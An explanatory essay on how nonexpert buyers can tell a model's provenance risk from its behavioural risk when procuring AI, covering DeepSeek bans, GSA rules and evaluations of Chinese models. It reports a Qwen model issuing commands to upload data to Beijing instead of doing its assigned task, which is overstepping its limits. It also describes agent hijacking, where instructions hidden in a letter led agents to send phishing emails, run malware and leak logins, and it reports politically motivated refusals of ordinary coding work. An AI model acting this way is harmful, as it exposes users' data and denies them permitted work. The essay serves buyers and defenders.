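# Provenance risk and behavioral risk in AI models: what helps nonexpert buyers tell them apart

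## The separate risks in buying an AI model

Companies and public agencies buy AI models to summarize documents, answer customers, write software and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks. Most of these are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. A model's output for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) learned in training. Many of the people who approve these purchases are nonexpert buyers, who don't know how to test a model themselves but can see its brand and its maker's home country.

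Those two facts bear on provenance risk, which depends on who made or controls a model and which government can compel them. A buyer can't tell from them where its documents go, what the system can do once it has access to its files, or how the model tends to answer. There are four broad views on how buyers should decide. Some people would have them screen suppliers by country and company. Others would accept a model from anywhere, provided the buyer controls the computers it runs on and tests it. A third group relies on labels and vendors' disclosures, and a fourth on certificates from outside bodies. It is hard to judge any of these approaches without first knowing which risk it is meant to reduce.

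### Where each risk arises

Suppose a city's social services department wants a model to summarize case files and draft letters. The files contain names, diagnoses and debts.

Data-flow risk arises in the service and depends on where prompts, files and outputs travel, who stores them and who can demand access to them. When a caseworker pastes a file into an AI service, the text goes to whoever runs the computers behind it. If the server is badly chosen, the file is just as exposed with an excellent model as with a poor one.

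Deployment risk depends on how the buyer sets up the system's permissions, tools, updates and human checks. If the model only drafts letters for a caseworker to read, the caseworker can correct a mistake, but if the department also lets the model send the letters and change payments, the same mistake affects the money someone needs for rent. Most of this risk comes from the buyer's setup, although a supplier that runs the service decides part of that setup, including, most importantly, when the model changes.

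Trained-in behavioral risk comes from tendencies stored in a model's weights, so it is present wherever the model runs. A model that plays down certain subjects will do so whether it runs on a server in Beijing or on a city government's own computers.

The three risks are separate, but they can interact. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, tested one of Alibaba's Qwen models by asking it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model instead issued commands to upload a test string to a storage site in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere had given the test machine no route to the internet. Cohere wrote that it would have succeeded on a laptop with ordinary network access. In this case, only a deployment setting kept a tendency in the weights from becoming a data flow.

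Cohere competes with Alibaba, which is a reason for some caution. The behavior was also rare, occurring in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a correct rule when run again. A department that tried the model 1,000 times before buying would have had at most about a one percent chance of seeing the behavior. But a service handling ten million steps a week could, by Cohere's estimate, see up to 100 such calls.

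### Provenance as a cause of the other risks

Provenance is better treated as something that can cause each of the other three risks, by a different route each time, than as a fourth item on the risk sheet. If the department has already marked a service down because a foreign government can demand the files, marking it down again for having a foreign maker counts the same danger twice. And if the department runs the model on its own machines, a separate "foreign maker" item would still mark the model down, even though the maker holds none of the department's files.

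One route is to compel a supplier to hand over data. Arbetsförmedlingen (2026), Sweden's public employment service, raised a similar worry about contractors that deliver its services, though not about AI. In a submission to the Swedish government, it wrote that a supplier from a hostile state could use access to the agency's systems to map dissidents. It said it would welcome a legal basis for restricting suppliers from countries outside the EU that have no free trade agreement. In this argument, the supplier's nationality matters because the supplier gets access, so a supplier without access would not pose this particular danger.

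A government could also order a supplier to change the product, such as by releasing a harmful update. At least one government outside China has already given an order that affected a supplier's customers. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic cut off access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order cited national security, as Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. According to AFP's *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026), the company said that to comply it had to disable both models for every customer, three days after it had launched Fable 5. This was a withdrawal rather than a harmful update, but a government could pressure a supplier to do either, because whoever operates a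 service can change it or switch it off.

The remaining route is through training. Chinese rules on generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values". In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reported odd behavior in a Chinese model. It suggested training to satisfy these rules as one possible explanation, but said it lacked the information to determine the cause. A government that influences training in this way needs no later access to the buyer, because any effect is already in the weights the buyer downloads.

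All three risks can also arise with no government involved. Staff paste files into the wrong window, administrators grant too many permissions, and training produces behavior that nobody intended. Cohere could not tell whether the attempted upload was left over from training or was a deliberate way to contact the developer. The answer would matter to the city in deciding whether to trust Alibaba again, but the immediate remedy in either case is to close the network route.

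### One model, five purchases

How much each route matters depends on how the department buys the model. Some makers keep their weights private and sell only access. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own or a third party's computers. The same Chinese open-weight model can reach the department in several ways. Caseworkers can use the maker's app. The department's software can send text to the maker's computers through a programming interface (API). A domestic cloud company can download the weights and rent out access. Or the department can download them and run the model on its own servers.

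Buyers may also not notice that a domestic firm can take the Chinese model, train it further on, say, local law and languages, and sell the result under its own name. The Chinese model is then the base model, and the domestic firm's product is a derived model.

| How the department buys | Data-flow risk | Deployment risk | Trained-in behavioral risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's app | Files go to the maker, and the maker's government can demand them | The maker picks the version, filters and updates; the department controls little more than who uses the app, and for what | Present; the app's filters may mask it or add to it |
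| The maker's programming interface | Files still go to the maker | The department picks tools, permissions and checks; the maker still controls versions and updates | Same weights, same tendencies |
| A domestic cloud host | Files go to the host and not to the maker; the governments with power over the host can demand them | The department picks tools, permissions and checks; the host controls versions and updates | Same, if the host runs the same weights |
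| The department's own servers | Files stay inside, unless the setup gives the model a way out | Everything falls to the department, updates included | Same |
| A domestic product derived from the model | Depends on where the vendor runs it | The vendor and the department share the work | Partly inherited, partly new |

The largest change in the table is between the second and third rows, when the maker stops receiving the files. From the third row on, the maker would have none of the department's data to hand over under a Chinese order. If it were ordered to ship a bad update, the order would work only if the host or the department chose to install the update. Moving from the app to the programming interface doesn't change where the files go. It gives the department more control over what the model may do, but also more ways to make mistakes in using that control.

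"Domestic" in the third row can mislead, because a data center inside the country may belong to a company with a foreign parent. More than one government may then have a claim on what the data center stores. Provenance risk remains, but it has moved from the maker of the model to the owner of the host.

Deployment risk does not fall steadily down the table, either. If the department runs the model on its own servers, it gains control but also takes over work that a supplier used to do: closing security holes, keeping logs, and deciding when to replace the model. A small department with two technicians may do this work worse than a cloud company would. The maker cannot alter a downloaded copy remotely, but each new version is a new set of weights, and what the department learned about the old version may no longer hold.

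The last column hardly changes across the first four rows, because hosting determines who sees the files and who controls the updates but doesn't change the weights. A buyer who moves the model from the maker's app to a local server and then reports the "China problem" solved has dealt with the data flow, but the model keeps every tendency it learned in training. However, an app usually adds its own filters, so caseworkers who switch from the app to the bare model may see answers that the filters used to block, or the reverse.

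The fifth row is the least clear-cut because further training can change a model, sometimes a lot, and a vendor can use it to remove tendencies as well as add them. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, tested models from ten companies, some of them original Chinese models and some built on top of those. It looked for "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's practice of steering public opinion by shaping what people are told as well as by withholding things. None of the ten companies' models was completely free of it, and developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove it. The study was qualitative, and even a slight trace of information guidance would mean a model was not "completely free" of it. The findings support the claim that models can inherit this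 tendency, but the department can't use them to determine how much of it a given product keeps.

The department may not know that it is in the fifth row. Colville and colleagues point out that the licenses on Chinese open models are loose enough that a company has no legal duty to say which base model it used. In the first half of 2025, developers used Alibaba's Qwen models as the base for 39 percent of all the fine-tuned models (models trained further for a purpose) created on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Some vendors disclose their base model. AI Singapore, the country's national AI program, built the latest version of its language model for Southeast Asia on Qwen3-32B, according to Yicai Global (2025), after basing an earlier version on Llama, from the American company Meta. A buyer who screened both versions by the developer's nationality would have recorded "Singapore"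 each time, despite the change from an American base model to a Chinese one.

### What a brand name covers

CrowdStrike had to explain what it meant by "DeepSeek" before reporting any results, because the name can refer to several things. It can mean a Chinese company, the family of models that company has published (including the large DeepSeek-R1 of January 2025), or the smartphone app and programming interface that give access to those models. People also use "R1" for smaller "distilled" versions of that model, which developers made by training existing smaller models on answers from the full-size one.

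When a city council resolves not to use DeepSeek, it could mean any of the first four rows of the table, and perhaps the fifth. A ban on the app addresses a data flow. A ban on the weights, wherever they run, only makes sense as a response to trained-in behavior or as a refusal to deal with the company. If the council writes only "DeepSeek" in the resolution, a technician running a distilled version on an offline server cannot tell whether to turn it off.

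That technician's model may not have a clear nationality in any case. One of the distilled versions that CrowdStrike tested started with the weights of Meta's Llama, an American model, and was then trained on answers from the full Chinese model. CrowdStrike found that it largely shared the full model's pattern of behavior, sometimes in a more extreme form. To find out where a derived model got its behavior, a buyer therefore has to ask what the developer trained it on as well as which base model it used.

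CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly to exclude any filters in the app or the interface. Its findings therefore concern the last column of the table and reveal little about what an app user would have seen.

Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models, which is why so many other products are built on them. But its top Qwen models since late 2025 are closed, as DeepLearning.AI noted in *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. A bid that promises "Qwen, hosted on your own servers" may be possible with one model and impossible with another, so the department needs the exact model name and version to check it.

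### The Swedish agency and RISE's reply

In late 2025 a Swedish public agency stopped using an AI language model, and the headlines focused on the model's country of origin. RISE, Sweden's state research institute, replied that the debate did not distinguish between cloud services, running models locally, and how models behave. It said agencies were halting technically reasonable projects because of this confusion, not because of actual risks.

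RISE notes that an organization can often use the same model as an outside cloud service or run it on servers it controls. With the cloud service, data leave the organization, which then needs legal agreements and technical protection. With local operation, all processing stays inside. In that case, RISE concluded, a model is not automatically more dangerous because it was made in a particular country. The institute did not claim that local operation is safe, but said that it replaces questions about outsiders' access with questions about permissions, logging, updates, wrong answers and the model's access to internal systems. Training also affects how a model answers, whether it took place in China, the United States or Europe. Some models avoid or tone down politically sensitive subjects, often so subtly that users notice only over time which perspectives are missing.

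This correction to the headlines is sound, but it does not show that the agency was wrong. RISE named neither the agency nor the model, and it did not say how the agency had been running the model. Whether the agency was right to stop depends on that. If staff were sending documents to the maker's own service, stopping was an ordinary response to a data-flow risk, and the maker's country was relevant because it determined who could demand the documents. If the model ran on the agency's own servers, that reason does not apply, and the agency would have needed a different one, either a weakness in its setup or something in how the model behaved. RISE also has a stake, since it runs a partnership that promotes AI on Swedish and European infrastructure.

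A skeptic could fairly question RISE's request for the same care whatever a model's origin. If origin helps predict how a maker trained its model, a buyer with limited time might reasonably test some models harder than others, even when running them on its own servers. Whether origin does help predict this is an empirical question, and RISE offered no evidence either way.

A later Swedish decision came with a stated reason. From October 26, 2026, staff at the Government Offices, which serve the prime minister and the ministries, could no longer open ChatGPT or Claude, both American products, from their work computers. Euronews headlined its story "Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude." According to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), a Ukrainian report drawing on Swedish public radio and television, the head of digitalization was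 worried about information security when staff use AI whose developers have no formal agreement with the office. Microsoft's Copilot, also American, stayed available, and some staff could still use ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform called Intric. The office had closed one route to these products and kept another, which is a decision about data flow and deployment, although the headline reads like a verdict on two brands.

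*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), a Stanford policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, urges governments to base their policies on a detailed understanding of how people use the models in practice. The Government Offices' decision fits that advice fairly well. The same decision would not have helped the French Treasury, which suspended a trial of Qwen in 2026 because officials found that the model's answers on sensitive economic and policy work leaned toward China, according to *French Treasury Halts Use of Alibaba's Qwen AI Over Biased Outputs* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Moving the model to a server in Paris would not have changed those answers. Further training might have changed them, or the Treasury could have kept the model for work that does not involve China.

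## The case for choosing by country and company

A buyer can accept that running a Chinese model on a server in Paris keeps files away from the Chinese government and still refuse every Chinese model. People who hold this view argue that nonexpert buyers need a rule they can apply when they buy, and that a supplier's home country is one of the few facts about a model that anyone can look up.

Suppose the city's social services department has six bids and nobody on staff who can test a language model. A clerk can find each bidder's home country in an afternoon, but testing the models takes specialists, and even they can miss harmful behavior. A thousand trial runs would very probably have missed the upload that Cohere saw in Qwen, and a developer could train a model to misbehave only under conditions that testers are unlikely to try.

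If the department turns down a harmless Chinese model, it loses the difference in price and quality between that model and the next-best bid, whereas accepting a harmful one may permanently expose case files. So the rule makes most sense where a close substitute exists, and less where the Chinese model is much cheaper.

The department also doesn't have to work out the rule itself. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies, reviews evidence about risky suppliers and recommends which ones to exclude. Its members can draw on intelligence that a city clerk doesn't have access to, and thousands of purchasers then apply their judgment. The best argument for screening by origin is probably that it doesn't require nonexperts to judge anything.

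### What Chinese law requires of suppliers

The legal argument applies to suppliers that hold a buyer's data or control its updates. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this argument about DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek's terms put the service under mainland Chinese law, and its privacy policy places user data in China. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence agencies, so the government can get the data without the legal process that a rule-of-law country would require. The Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025) makes the stronger claim that Chinese companies must share any data the government requests.

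Critics most often cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, in force since 2017. It requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know of that work. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request such help. The Cybersecurity Law, also in force since 2017, requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies when those agencies are protecting national security or investigating crimes. Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law requires organizations to cooperate when the same agencies need data for those purposes, but the agencies must first complete strict approval procedures.

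These provisions are broad, but they apply only to lawful requests made for intelligence, security or criminal investigations. However, none of them requires an independent court to approve a request, so the state mostly checks its own demands.

The duty of secrecy may matter most to a buyer. A Chinese supplier that had received an intelligence request could not lawfully admit it, so a buyer learns little by asking even an honest supplier. On this point, screening by origin has an advantage over a questionnaire.

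American law can also compel suppliers to hand over data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad, and a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer. The provider can contest these orders in court, which is an important difference. Still, a Swedish agency that screens by origin is comparing two legal systems, and it can't assume that only one of them can compel a supplier to hand over its files.

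The legal argument applies to downloaded weights only if a government could order a developer to build in harmful behavior before release. The general duty to assist might cover such an order, but the provisions don't mention it.

China's "core socialist values" rule is a firmer legal basis for a milder worry about training. The rule is part of the country's 2023 measures on generative AI, which apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, although *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American government contractor Booz Allen, states that it binds all AI models and their data. Even so, a developer that publishes the same weights at home and abroad will probably export whatever it trained into them for the home market.

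### What governments did about DeepSeek

Within weeks of R1's release, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked the DeepSeek app or kept it off government devices. CSIS attributed this to concern about how the app managed data. South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked access from government computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

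Norway's parliament stopped the use of DeepSeek on equipment connected to its systems, following advice from the national security authority, and Denmark's parliament told members and staff not to use it on parliament-issued devices. The Swedish parliament's administration had no such plans. Söder (2025), a member of the Swedish parliament, asked the defense minister in a written question (*Kinesisk AI-tjänst inom svensk statsförvaltning*) why Sweden had no ban in its state administration, and called for a precautionary principle.

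These early measures are the easiest to defend, because a ministry can block a data flow to China without knowing anything about the weights.

American states went further in some respects. Virginia became the third state to act, after Texas and New York, when its governor signed an order on February 11, 2025. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), the order bars state employees from downloading or using "DeepSeek's AI" on state devices, contractors from doing so on state-owned or leased equipment, and anyone from doing so over the state's wireless networks. The wording seems to cover downloaded weights as well as the app if they are on state equipment. It is less clear whether it covers a contractor that runs DeepSeek on its own servers to serve Virginia. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills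 that also named other Chinese models.

Tennessee blocked DeepSeek on state devices and networks on January 30, 2025. Two months later, its AI Advisory Council recommended keeping the ban, extending it to "related models" and adding known variants to a list of disallowed software. Much of the council's evidence concerned the app and the company's security. It cited weak encryption, for example, and said DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million lines, including chat histories, open to the internet. Those are good reasons to block the app, but neither problem would affect a copy of the model's weights on a Tennessee server. The council also cited tests in which DeepSeek's R1 model complied with harmful requests, and that evidence does apply to the weights.

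One Senate bill would have executive agencies remove the DeepSeek app and any successor app or service offered by High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or by a company High Flyer owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Read literally, this definition leaves out a copy of the weights hosted by an American cloud company. In the House, Representative Darin LaHood hoped that a critical government evaluation of DeepSeek's models would win votes for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reported. The evaluation dealt with the models' behavior, so if a bill covers only the app, such evidence supports a wider ban than the bill proposes.

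The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the broadest measure, an order dated July 24, 2026, that it disclosed only in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they have. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*). It excludes national security systems, though a December 2025 law had already addressed DeepSeek on intelligence systems. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

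| Measure | App or online service | Weights on the agency's own machines | Other firms' products built on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean ministries, February 2025 | Yes, on government computers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Norwegian and Danish parliaments, February 2025 | Yes, on work equipment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Virginia's order, February 2025 | Yes, on state devices and networks | Apparently yes | Unclear |
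| Tennessee's block and its council's advice, early 2025 | Yes, on state devices and networks | Yes, in the council's advice | Yes, in the council's advice on contracts |
| Senate bill | Yes | No, read literally | Only if High Flyer or a company it owns provides them |
| DHS order, July 2026 | Yes | Apparently yes, as a DeepSeek product | Yes |

DHS's reasons fit the first column much better than the last. It cited servers in China, the powers of Chinese intelligence, the personal details DeepSeek collects at sign-up, and flaws in the iPhone app. None of these applies to an American firm's product that runs DeepSeek's weights in Virginia. The only reason that does apply is a one-sentence claim that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." DHS may have better unpublished evidence, since it acted on a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council. But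 a city that wants to copy the order can only go by the published reasons, and those justify banning the service more than banning the weights.

Agencies with a "compelling justification" can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issuance. Counted from July 24, that period ended on September 22, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. An agency that first learned in October that one of its vendors had built on DeepSeek may have been too late to ask.

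The order also applies to only one company. It doesn't cover other Chinese developers, including Alibaba, although one of Alibaba's Qwen models did worst in the tests that Booz Allen published in support of a ban.

### From "American AI" to foreign control

Another federal agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), proposed a rule based on country. GSA runs contracts through which the rest of the government buys goods and services. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause circulated in March, would have required contractors to use only American AI systems, defined as those "developed and produced in the United States." Jenner's *AI for GSA Contractors*, a law firm's commentary, pointed out that the ban covered open-source components of foreign origin. A contractor would have had to check every part of its product for foreign authors,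 and British or French authors would have counted the same as Chinese ones.

By June the agency had replaced the ban with the criteria described in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Contractors were to use, as far as possible, models from companies incorporated in the United States and subject to US law. No foreign government should be able to compel disclosure of the data. Entities under the direction or influence of an adversary government could not develop or operate the core model, the data storage or the part that generates answers. Incidental foreign components were acceptable if they brought no security risk or foreign control.

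The June text is a better rule because it addresses the danger directly, where a supplier's nationality was only a proxy. It is also harder to apply, so it loses much of what made origin attractive to nonexpert buyers. A clerk can look up a supplier's country but needs a lawyer to determine whether a foreign government could compel disclosure. Letson and colleagues expected that contractors would have to document a risk assessment for any model with non-American parts.

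GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), contractors need not pass down the terms on origin and foreign control for a "fully open" model, one whose developer has published the training code and data as well as the weights. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that open-weight models don't get that exception. DeepSeek and Qwen publish weights without the full training data, so the exception would not cover the Chinese models that buyers are most likely to encounter.

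The distinction is a reasonable response to trained-in behavioral risk, since outsiders can search published training data for the source of a problem. It does little to control where data goes, because buyers can run both kinds of model equally well on their own servers. Nvidia, whose chips run models from any country, had told GSA over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA partly agreed, and in the final clause it extended the obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data.

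By mid-November 2026, the U.S. government had imposed no comparable limits on private companies' use of Chinese models. Officials had considered several, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a license. In November 2026 a Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), described a milder idea: requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped the publicity would discourage companies from using them.

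One of those companies would be Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. Airbnb replied that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers, which keep the data separate. If so, a notice reading "uses Chinese AI" would be true, but many customers would take it to mean that their messages go to China.

### Booz Allen's call for a ban

Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells technology and consulting to American defense, civil and security agencies, wants a much broader rule. After testing four Chinese models and one American model on programming tasks in May 2026, it urged the government to "default-block" Chinese and other untrusted models from government and critical infrastructure. It also wants contractors to remove such models from their development tools. The ban would apply wherever the models run, because Booz Allen believes the largest risks lie in the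 weights themselves.

The best argument for choosing by country and company is that a buyer who waits for proof may get it too late to use it. American telecom companies bought cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE for years before the US government organized a response, and removing it has cost billions of dollars and is still going on. Code written by a model could be harder to remove than a radio mast, since it stays in a product after the buyer stops using the model, and nobody may remember which lines the model wrote.

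Booz Allen also argues that because China has approved no leading American model for public use, the United States should have "no qualms" about treating Chinese models the same way. That may be a fair point in trade policy, but it doesn't help the city judge whether its case files are safe.

Booz Allen's proposed standard would also exclude more models than its proposed ban. The standard rules out models "that cannot be proven trustworthy and reliable," but nobody knows how to prove that of any large language model, so taken literally it would exclude the American ones too. The ban would also cover Kimi K2.5, even though Booz Allen reports that this model, one of the four Chinese models, was an exception to the pattern of weaker code. For ordinary companies, the firm recommends a milder policy and accepts that testing can sometimes replace a ban. It advises them to keep untrusted foreign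 models out of sensitive programming work unless someone has tested the models independently and the company controls them by contract and monitors them.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings. It ran the tests on its own platform, and in the report it advertises its investment in the "expertise, tools, and tradecraft" for analyzing foreign models. A ban would lead agencies and contractors to seek help tracing the models in their software, which is the sort of work the firm sells. Its findings may still be right, and it did state that it had no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. But a buyer should want someone with less to gain to repeat the tests before treating the results as grounds for a national rule.

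### How people use origin as a signal

A rule based on origin is easy to apply partly because people already consider origin when they judge AI, though less crudely than the rule does. In 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, surveyed more than 1,000 users worldwide. Jiang (2025), in *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, reported that 71 percent of American respondents and 87 percent of EU respondents were willing to use Chinese models. More than half of the respondents in both places would do so only on infrastructure outside China, so they distinguished a model's maker from its host. But they were AI users, who presumably know more about hosting than most executives do, and they were reporting intentions rather than making purchases.

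In 2026, the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 members of the general public in 15 countries. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reported that clear majorities in 11 of the countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. But people trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American ones just behind. China drew both strong trust and strong distrust, and 19 percent of non-Americans said they did not trust an American model.

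If Germans trust German models most and Indians trust Indian ones, the models' behavior can't explain the whole pattern, since the same model would rank differently depending on who was asked. The preference could still be sensible as a view about law and data. A domestic supplier answers to courts that the buyer can use, and more than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country. But the preference wouldn't show which model gives better answers. Distrust also didn't much change which models people used, since most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

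An experiment can separate the effect of a label from that of the product more cleanly than a poll can. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, a study of nationalism and attitudes to AI, presented the same model, with the same performance, as the work of the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. The project also included a survey experiment, with what the researchers call a diverse domestic sample, and an analysis of social media. From the three studies, the researchers concluded that people judge AI by the geopolitical identity it represents as well as by what it can do.

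None of the three projects set out to sample procurement officers, who work with written criteria and may have to defend a choice to an auditor. These duties might weaken the effect of a national label, or might strengthen it if officers expect more blame for a Chinese model that fails than for an American one that fails in the same way.

### Domestic brands and approved suppliers

The rule is easy to apply only when the clerk can see where a model comes from. DHS has banned third-party products built on DeepSeek, but Udinmwen (2026) reported in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies will find them very hard to track. The Tennessee council had warned in 2025 that cheap Chinese models would tempt vendors, so "trusted" software might contain code derived from DeepSeek or pass the state's data to DeepSeek's servers in China through a programming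 interface.

The second possibility is more urgent for the city. A vendor from the next town could be sending case files to Beijing, and a clerk who screens by the bidder's country would pass it. The same clerk might reject a vendor that openly offers Qwen on the city's own servers, even though the files would stay on those servers. The council responded by asking vendors how they process state data and prohibiting DeepSeek-based models by contract. That helps, but the clerk now has to rely on vendors for information instead of looking it up, and vendors don't always disclose their base model.

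A screen by country also gives the buyer no information about the suppliers that pass. GSA evidently doesn't think American control is enough. Its clause lets the government run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, suspend a model at any time, and require notice within seven days of any material change that makes the model noticeably worse or weakens its safeguards. A city that has a list of approved countries but no such terms has less protection from its American supplier than the federal government thought necessary for itself.

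In early 2026, after a dispute between the US Defense Department and the American developer Anthropic, all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The department had demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's model for "all lawful purposes," according to Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a law firm's note. In American defense procurement law, "supply-chain risk" means the danger that an adversary will sabotage a system or spy through it, but this dispute was about whether the supplier or the customer decides what the model may be used for.

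An executive who saw only the designation would probably have wrongly assumed that it concerned espionage. An agency that screened by country would have approved Anthropic and still lost access to the product. Like a DeepSeek user in July, it would have needed a replacement and a record of where the model was in use.

People who favor screening by origin can fairly say that the dispute supports their main premise, because a government put pressure on a supplier. But that government was the buyer's own, so for a buyer abroad, the June order that made Anthropic withdraw two models is the more relevant warning. A Swedish agency that takes legal compulsion seriously has to screen its American suppliers the same way as its Chinese ones.

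## Does a model's origin predict how it behaves?

When a department runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the maker's country matters mainly as a clue to what the model learned in training. Since 2025, several organizations have tested how reliable that clue is, usually by giving Chinese and American models the same tasks.

A model's country of origin helps a buyer predict its behavior only if models from one country resemble each other more than they resemble models from elsewhere. Buyers therefore have to compare the differences between countries with the differences within each one, but most of the published studies included too few American models to show the variation within each country. Even so, it is fairly clear that origin predicts political censorship well but is a poor guide to the security of the code a model writes.

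### Political answers and refusals

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

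CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI asked it about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has set talking points and measured the average share of those points that the model went along with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported a share of about 26 percent in Chinese but 7 percent in English, and the model was barely censored in Spanish and Arabic. The share in Chinese was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

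A department that tests this model only in English before buying it will see little of the censorship. If the department then uses the model to answer residents in Chinese, residents will get noticeably more censored answers than the department saw in testing.

Hirundo, a company that sells tools for removing unwanted behavior from models, also tested one of Alibaba's Qwen models in October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models*, reported that nearly nine in ten of the model's responses on sensitive geopolitical topics showed censorship or political bias. Hirundo and CAISI both found signs of censorship, but they tested different models and scored them differently, so the gap between 26 percent and nearly 90 percent doesn't mean that Qwen is three times as censored as Kimi.

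Censorship can also mean refusing to do a task. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, the model refused 45 percent of the time. Western models almost always wrote the code. Sometimes R1 planned the task in detail in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike was running only the model's weights, so it concluded that the refusals come from the model itself.

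Booz Allen tried to distinguish political refusals from ordinary caution. It asked models to build tools for US government agencies, such as a program to simulate an invasion, and wrote each task in two versions, one about China and one about Russia. A model that is only wary of military work should refuse both. Booz Allen wrote in its technical appendix that every Chinese model accepted the Russia version and refused the China version "in all cases."

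Its own chart contradicts this. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* gives average refusal rates on the China-related tasks of 80 percent for MiniMax M2.5, 54 percent for Qwen3-Coder, 32 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 8 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model in the study, refused 2 percent. Booz Allen may have meant that each Chinese model refused each task at least once over repeated runs, but the chart is the better guide for a buyer. Based on these rates, a buyer has reason to expect some refusals from a Chinese model, but can't tell from its origin whether the rate will be closer to 8 percent or 80 percent.

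Origin is a clue here because Chinese developers that serve the public at home all face the same rule on "core socialist values." American developers don't share a party line in that way, so knowing the company behind a model can be more useful than knowing the country. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, gave the example of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

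How much this matters depends on the buyer's work. The Swedish Defence Research Agency examined DeepSeek in 2026 for use in public administration. It found no technical backdoors, and no misleading functions beyond "boilerplate responses" on Chinese foreign policy and party matters, according to Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke in the Taipei Times. A social services department could summarize case files for years without seeing one of those responses, but the French Treasury, which works on economic policy, had a similar problem with Qwen during a trial.

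### Hijacking and jailbreaks

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) will read while it works. For example, a letter to the social services department could contain a line telling the agent to send the case file to another address. NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

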